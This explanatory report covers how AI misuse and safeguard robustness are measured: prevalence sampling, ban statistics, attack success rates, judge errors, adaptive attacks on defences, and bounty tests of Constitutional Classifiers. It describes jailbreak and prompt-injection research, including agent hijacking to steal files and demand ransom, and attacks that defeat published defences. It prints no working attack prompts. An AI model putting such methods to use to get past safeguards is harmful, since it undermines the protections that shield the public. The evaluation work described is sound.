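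Deciding what counts as a bad response is also hard. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Williams and colleagues later published rates for GPT-5.4's own failures. In real conversations, automated graders found 32.1 violations concerning emotional reliance per 100,000 turns, 5.2 concerning mental health and 3.7 concerning self-harm. The simulation had forecast 10.6 for emotional reliance, about a third of the observed rate.

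### Bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. It also reports how many banned users appealed and how many bans it reversed:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
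| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for late 2024, and the number fell by more than a third in the next half-year, before the later surge. More misuse could explain the surge, but so could more users or better detection. The reasons for bans may have changed too. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described bans as a response to violations of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions, and a ban for using Claude in an unsupported region is weak evidence of harmful output.

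The share of successful appeals more than tripled in 2026, which may mean that Anthropic was banning more innocent users. But it can't be used to calculate the share of all bans that were correct, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. If they were, roughly 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes, compared with only 42,000 if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. Anthropic could narrow this range by re-checking a random sample of bans, as Meta does with its enforcement actions.

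The number of child-safety reports a company makes depends heavily on how it detects abuse material. US companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to law enforcement. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. At that time it relied on hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A newly made image has no match, so it would not have been counted.

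Anthropic later added classifiers that can recognise new material. Of the 15,079 reports it submitted in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material, so the classifier accounts for only a small part of the increase. The rest could come from more uploads of known images or from wider scanning.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the same six months, over eight times Anthropic's total, but gives no totals for bans or appeals. ChatGPT's very large audience could account for much of the difference, so it does not mean that OpenAI has a worse problem or better detection. OpenAI also notes that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders.

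Enforcement counts can't show how much misuse a company failed to detect. A company that bans 5,000 abusive accounts may have caught half of 10,000, leaving 5,000 active, or a tenth of 50,000, leaving 45,000 active.

### How rare a failure can a sample rule out?

Even a large random sample may contain no violations of the most serious kind. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate in this situation. If a fraction *p* of all replies are violations, the probability that *n* independently chosen replies contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

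(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If a grader finds no violations in a million replies, the true rate is therefore at most about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the grader recognises every violation. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of the rule of three to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. With about 700,000 sampled replies, this gave an upper limit of 2.9 per 100,000 replies for each type, nearly seven times the limit from the standard rule. A type occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, so it would be very unlikely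 to appear fewer than ten times.

At the scale of ChatGPT, rates below these limits can still mean many failures. If a chatbot wrote one billion replies a day, an assumed round number, OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 would mean 86,000 replies a day that violate the harassment policy, before any outer safeguard acts. Its forecast of 0.07% for sexual content would mean 700,000 violations a day. A developer that found no instances of some graver failure in a million random replies could rule out more than about 3,000 such failures a day, but not 1,000 or 2,000.

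OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Assuming a billion replies a day, behaviour at that rate would appear in 5,000 of them. A failure that happens once in ten million replies would still occur 100 times a day, but ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million replies with no failures.

Williams and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with stratified sampling, which Meta and YouTube already use. But old conversations may not trigger failures that a new model's abilities make possible, so OpenAI still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe failures.

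## What does an attack success rate measure?

Developers attack their own models to find rare and severe failures, and usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR). The ASR depends on four choices: which goals the testers list, which attacks they try, how they combine repeated attempts, and who or what judges success. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that researchers often compare ASRs based on different choices and draw unsupported conclusions about safety.

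They compare the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures don't show that the new treatment is better if the researchers counted survival after two years for one group and after three years for the other. An ASR, like a survival rate, estimates an underlying probability. Two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and both estimates are accurate.

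Many of the examples below involve models from 2023 and 2024. They show how measurement can go wrong, but they do not indicate how safe current models are.

### The list of goals

An ASR is an average over a list of supposedly harmful requests, and some lists include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another team had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. One request asked about the subscription model of adult websites. Ten were meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but answering would have clearly broken the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The other team had reported an ASR of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much of that figure may come from answers that the rules allowed.

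Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. If a list contains blatant requests about crime and subtle ones about hate speech, the ASR may be higher for hate speech only because those requests are harder to recognise.

An average also gives every goal the same weight, however serious it is. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, such as an email. CAISI tried to make an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) perform five malicious tasks, and succeeded 57% of the time on average. One was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete a user's files and then demand a ransom. Swapping the success rates of these two tasks would greatly change the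 danger but leave the average the same.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 0.01, the result depends almost entirely on how many attempts the tester allows:

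| Attempts per goal | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. The inventors of a jailbreak method reported an ASR of 0.89 for it on Meta's Llama 2 13B, and 0.31 for an older method. They generated 392 responses to each request with their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. They generated only one response to each request with the older method. The new method may still be better, but this comparison can't show that, because even an attack that works 1% of the time would nearly always succeed at least once in 392 attempts.

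Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent each of the 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness of the model's responses set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported ASR of 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the result suggests that some elaborate jailbreaks add little to repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new jailbreak to show that it beats this baseline.

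Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on three small open models. On one model, an attack that could generate up to 25 responses per goal had an ASR of 64%, while another that generated one had 32%. When both could generate up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The lower limit also cut the first attack from five lines of search to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

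### When some goals are harder than others

The formula above assumes that every goal has the same value of *p*, which is rarely true. In one invented list of 100 goals, each attempt at any goal has a 1% chance of success. In a second invented list of 100, every attempt at one goal succeeds and every attempt at the other 99 fails. Both lists have an expected ASR of 1% with one attempt per goal. With 392 attempts per goal, the expected ASR rises to 98% for the first list but stays at 1% for the second.

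CAISI found the same effect when its testers tried each of the five malicious tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently carried a 57% chance of success, the testers would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on all five tasks, so the agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

A tester who wants to know what thousands of attempts would achieve therefore has to estimate how *p* varies across goals. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the results of a small number of attempts. For large numbers of attempts, their model gives a simple rule:

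share of goals unbroken after *N* attempts ≈ share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^*b*

The exponent *b* comes from the fitted curve, and a larger *b* means that the share of unbroken goals shrinks faster as attempts increase. For example, if 20% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and *b* is 0.3, about 10% should be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, was wrong by 12 points. The simpler method tends to underestimate the ASR because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of success, even if the true chance is 1 in 500. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the simpler method predicted 77%, Feng and colleagues predicted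 89%, and the measured ASR was 93%.

They also found that an attack with a lower ASR than another on the first attempt could overtake it by the fifteenth. A one-attempt ASR is therefore a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can do. However, automated judges decided which attempts counted as successes in these tests, so the judges' mistakes could account for some of the rise in ASR with more attempts.

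### How judge errors change the result

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these mistakes when each goal gets one response:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the definition of a successful attack. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successful, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successful.

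In their example, two AI systems are equally safe, with α = 0.5 for both, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Yet the expected ASR is 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other. It follows that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. A larger share of the judge's errors on the first system are false positives, where it counts a failed attack as a success. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't make the comparison fair if their response styles lead it to make different errors.

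The choice of judge can reverse which of two models has the higher attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study of two Anthropic models in which a judge based on fixed rules put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that one attack in a thousand succeeds, so α = 0.001, and that the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. Then:

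expected ASR = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0109

The measured rate is about eleven times the true rate, and roughly 92% of the reported successes are false. A developer with a very strong safeguard would need an extremely accurate judge, or people to check every reported success, to show how strong the safeguard is.

Repeated attempts make this worse because the judge gets more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would mark 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 failed attempts at each. This assumes the errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain kind of response, errors may cluster on fewer goals.

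### How accurate are automated judges?

The crudest automated judge searches for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts any response without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a language model that followed detailed grading instructions. For one family of attacks, the keyword search gave an ASR of 96.0% and the language model 2.7%. That family ranked first of eight under the keyword search and last under the language model. The researchers also read the final responses from one of the attacked models and found that 31 of 50 restated the request without answering it.

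They also sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. The keyword search counted at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of requests, and the language model for 50%. An informal manual check found at least one success for about 42%. With a single attempt per request, all three judges reported 0%. The size of the increase therefore depended heavily on the judge, but repetition probably did produce real failures.

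Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled. One was a classifier built for HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The others were small general-purpose language models with short grading instructions. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, gives the ASR that each judge would report for the same responses:

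| Judge | Precision | Recall | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models, and larger models might do much better. Still, high precision is not enough. Nearly everything the two Qwen models flagged was harmful, but they missed most of the harmful responses, so using them to measure attack success would make a weak safeguard look strong.

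The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate here, but these responses came from the set its developers had assembled to validate it. It did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models. The data were then balanced so that half the responses were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B to plain harmful requests, the classifier was right only 45% of the time. Averaged over attacks and models, the accuracy of the four judges tested was only slightly better than chance.

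The judges would be much more accurate across all responses than in this test. To save labour, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals that are easy to classify. But a high ASR depends on the flagged responses, so errors among them can still distort it badly.

The problem was especially serious for an attack that generates up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision. This correction is rough because it ignores how many responses were flagged for each goal. If only 20% of flags are correct, a goal with one flagged response has a 20% chance of being a real success. With ten flagged responses whose errors are independent, the chance that at least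 one is real is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal before counting the goal as broken.

Multiplying by precision also ignores the successes that the judge missed. With one response per goal, the full correction is:

α = measured ASR × precision ÷ recall

For Qwen2.5-7B, this correction changes the reported 8% to the human figure of 45%, whereas multiplying by precision alone leaves it at about 8%. But the correction works only if precision and recall come from similar responses, because precision falls as real successes become rarer. According to Gao's figures, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless responses. If it did the same in a test where only 1% of attacks succeeded, the measured ASR would be about 17%, and about 6% of the flags would be correct.

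Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. Schwinn and colleagues counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A tester worried about dangerous knowledge might count only accurate and useful instructions. Both definitions are reasonable, but they can lead to very different ASRs.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

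Even with a perfect judge, a low ASR on a fixed set of known attacks is not a worst-case result, because the set contains only a few of the attacks within an attacker's budget. Developers can also train safeguards on published attacks. A safeguard that had memorised 500 known jailbreaks would have a 0% ASR on them, even if it missed every new one.

CAISI measured the difference on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was relatively good at resisting prompt injection when Anthropic updated it in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. They measured the ASR on different tasks from the ones they used to develop the attacks, so the increase did not come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked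 in three other simulated settings.

Researchers had learned the same lesson from adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018 relied on hiding the mathematical signal that common attacks follow. This stopped those attacks, but other attacks could get around it, so the models were not much harder to fool. Defenders then began to test against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, but many did so poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so a standard set of attacks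 could not have replaced studying each defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose original papers reported an ASR near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to the defence and ran it with plenty of computing power. They checked every success by hand to make sure it didn't come from a flaw in the scoring.

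The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences. One defence allowed 2% of a fixed set of attacks to succeed but 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of four filters had an ASR of 71%. Another defence depended partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. Its ASR was 76% against an attacker who didn't know and 95% against one who did, so secrecy provided some protection, but not much.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for an automated search. A case counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the result is good evidence that successful attacks existed, but not that a typical participant was better than the automated search.

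These results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero ASRs. They are less informative about which defence is best, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences in different ways. They also don't show what resources an attack would take in practice, because the researchers deliberately did not limit computing power and gave some attacks live feedback from the filters. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, even though filters fail against determined ones.

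## How is a safeguard tested against determined attackers?

Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attackers with plenty of computing power could defeat most of the defences they tried. If nearly every safeguard eventually fails, the ASR alone doesn't show whether one can be broken in ten minutes or only after weeks of skilled work. Some testers therefore measure the effort an attacker needs, often as the time taken to find the first universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most.

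### Measuring effort

In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a system with the developer's permission and record how long they take to succeed. A bug bounty pays a wider group of people for the weaknesses they report. In an automated search, software generates and tries the attacks, so testers can measure how many attempts success takes or how much it costs. All these results depend on the attackers' skill, the time they spend, the feedback they get and what counts as success.

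An attacker's skill can change the result of a test more than tenfold. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal. When an experienced red-teamer chose 500 combinations of the same building blocks, 385 (77%) were universal.

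In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The search excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended systems, so even the highest estimate is not a worst-case result.

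The 75% threshold for success was also stricter than it looks, because the automated judge missed some real successes. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 24% of them overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes on every biology request, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and fall short. The errors were probably spread less evenly across requests, since the team did find universal biology jailbreaks for an older Grok model, but the judge may have missed others.

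### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published several rounds of effort-based tests on its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. It then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

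Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that obtained answers to ten prohibited questions. An answer passed if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

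About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five.

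The most successful testers mostly exploited the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of the answers were. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so testers might have found a universal jailbreak if the ten questions had been easier.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a classifier failure, though it would have been a product failure if Anthropic had released the system in that state.

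In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make another guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports about 3,700 hours of work by 339 participants. Nobody got Claude to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

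The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. But real attackers have no one-week deadline and don't have to report what they find.

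### What can 1,000 hours without a jailbreak rule out?

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that they find none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/*t* on the rate, with 95% confidence. Testers who find nothing in 1,000 hours can therefore rule out a rate above one per 333 hours at that confidence level. This is a modest guarantee, because ten attackers working 40 hours a week would together put in 333 hours in less than a week.

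The same calculation for the 2025 bounty, with its 4,720 hours, gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours is well within that limit, so the two systems may have been equally strong even though testers found a universal jailbreak in only one. If the true rate was one per 3,700 hours for both, the bounty would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none.

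However, the rate is unlikely to be constant, because attackers learn as they go. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the four people who answered all eight questions in the demonstration each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Active testers in the earlier bounty averaged only about 26 hours, so many may have stopped too early. If success usually takes more than 30 hours, 1,000 hours of testing provide much stronger evidence when ten people work for 100 hours each than when 100 people work for ten hours each.

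The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test. A more skilled group may find jailbreaks at a higher rate, and the original hours of testing can't show how much higher.

New attack methods can have the same effect. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced what it believed was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Earlier human testing could not have set an upper bound on this method's success rate, because nobody was using it then.

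Finally, the limit no longer holds if the developer changes the system. Retraining a classifier may remove old weaknesses and create new ones, and raising its threshold so that it blocks fewer harmless requests may let more attacks through. Developers often test a prototype and then release something different, so this problem is common.

### Using the results to justify a release

In May 2025, Anthropic used its red-teaming results to argue that it could safely deploy a more capable model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, requires stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

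Anthropic expected that a non-expert would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak that kept the answers accurate and detailed. The non-expert would most likely use one that someone had published online. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be rare, because even skilled people in the demonstration needed about 50 hours to get through all eight questions. It also expected to notice published jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

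The report concluded that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For that to hold if a new one appeared every 30 days, Anthropic would have to notice and fix each one within three to six days. According to the report, simple fixes often take 1 to 10 days and more fundamental ones take weeks to months, so the estimate could be too optimistic if several difficult cases arose close together.

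The argument's main weakness is that the people in the demonstration attacked a different system from the one Anthropic was about to release. Anthropic acknowledged that the production classifiers might be less robust because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests. To compare the two, it replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty programme. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

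This result is encouraging, but it comes from a fixed set of attacks and doesn't show how well the new classifiers would hold up against attackers who adapt to them. Anthropic also had people attack pre-release versions. These testers found several jailbreaks, most of which produced badly degraded answers, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

Anthropic also tested whether it could repair weaknesses. It trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This shows that training on earlier attacks can help against later ones, but the test has a similar limitation because the later attackers were not responding to the new classifier.

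Anthropic interpreted its policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and did not claim that the safeguards would stop everyone. It acknowledged that protection was weaker where a little help would be enough. The 50-hour figure therefore supports the decision only if Anthropic is right that attackers need sustained help.

Anthropic continued to offer up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. It calculated that this would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. It also planned to watch for black markets, because people who found jailbreaks would have less reason to report them if criminals paid more than the bounty.

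### The 2026 classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later build of the 2025 design alongside three newer systems. The first, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. The second screens conversations with a classifier that uses less compute and sends only suspicious ones to the main classifier. The third, the final production version, does its first check with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and uses very little compute.

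Testers again tried to obtain answers to eight prohibited questions. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of them, using the half-detail bar:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
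| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The four complete successes against the 2025 design took an average of 27 hours each. The version attacked was practical to deploy and refused few harmless requests, whereas the prototype in the original bounty had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The prototype's 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak were therefore a poor guide to how a deployable version of the same design would perform.

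The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but testers found only one, which is too few to prove that this version is stronger. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. If the rate of discovery was constant, this rules out a rate above about one per 580 hours.

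The statistical evidence for the two-stage system was stronger. If it had been as weak as the 2025 design, 569,000 attempts would have produced about 3.3 complete successes on average, with a 4% chance of none. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, after substantial effort and with automated tools. The bounty measured the system's resistance only to the attackers who took part, who were less well equipped than these experts.

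Comparisons between the four systems are also imperfect because the systems protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments before testing the two-stage system. The success rate per attempt can be misleading too, because an attacker who uses software to send thousands of slight variations of a message will have a very low rate but may find a jailbreak in fewer hours than someone who writes each message by hand.

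### Comparing models by time to a jailbreak

AISI's most recent comparison across models, in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, includes two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then, so the improvement was in the effort an attack required. It saw little relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the gains mostly to developers' work on safeguards.

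The 40-fold ratio is imprecise because it comes from one success on each model. If jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate, the time to the first one varies so much that the times for two equally strong models would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The ratio also depends on what the testers already knew. They broke the first model with a publicly known attack but needed a new one for the second, and that change is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio.

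In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, called the time it takes to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric". He said his team took about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others. One model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a single time for a whole model could be very misleading.

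Readers also can't use the AISI report to decide which model is safest, because it doesn't name the models in these comparisons. AISI says it wants to illustrate broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". FAR.AI's leaderboard names the models it covers and uses the same attacks on each, which makes its ranking easier to interpret, but it includes only the kinds of attack that FAR.AI chose.

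The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that by May 2026, AISI's team had also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The drop from the earlier seven-hour result doesn't show that safeguards had weakened, because the two tests concerned different models and different kinds of misuse, and Davies says his team's methods keep improving. If attackers become twice as fast, a safeguard that still takes six hours to break is twice as strong as before.

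### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer a prohibited question can also make the answer worse. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Accuracy is especially important for novices, who often can't recognise a mistake. Testers therefore check both whether a jailbreak gets an answer and whether it damages the model's abilities.

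Testers can compare the answers with those of an unguarded model. According to the scores in the ASL-3 report, passing answers in the demonstration contained on average about 69% as much of the expected detail as the unguarded model's answers. But participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to improve their answers, and on most questions the average score was barely above the pass mark. Much of the missing detail may therefore be due to the rules of the contest.

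A cleaner test is to apply the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers. Cunningham and colleagues did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

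The more steps a project has, the less likely an attacker is to get detailed answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project had ten steps and the chances were independent, the attacker would get detailed answers to all ten only 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of the time. The attacker's true chance of success could be much higher, because an attacker can ask again and may manage with partial answers to some steps.

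Developers can't count on jailbreaks to reduce a model's ability this much. Given the large difference between the two GPQA results, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues did not measure accuracy in their own tests, but they cite 2026 work by Zhu and colleagues in which the loss disappeared as models became more capable.

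## How can the choice of measure reverse which defence looks better?

Prevalence and worst-case attack success rate can rank two safeguards in opposite orders, even if both measurements are perfectly accurate, because a safeguard can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### An invented example

Take an invented chatbot that receives 100 casual misuse attempts a day and one attempt by a determined attacker. Its developer has to choose between two defences:

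| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of casual attempts missed | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of stopping the determined attacker | 10% | 95% |
| Expected casual successes per day | 1 | 10 |
| Expected determined successes per day | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Expected failures per day | 1.9 | 10.05 |

If the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, prevalence is about 2 per million with Defence A and 10 per million with Defence B, so A looks five times better. But the determined attacker succeeds 90% of the time against A and 5% of the time against B, so B looks 18 times better on worst-case attack success rate.

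To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much worse a determined attacker's success is than a casual user's. Let a casual success do one unit of harm and a determined success do *S* units. The expected harm per day is then 1 + 0.9*S* with Defence A and 10 + 0.05*S* with Defence B. The two are equal when:

1 + 0.9*S* = 10 + 0.05*S*

0.85*S* = 9

*S* ≈ 10.6

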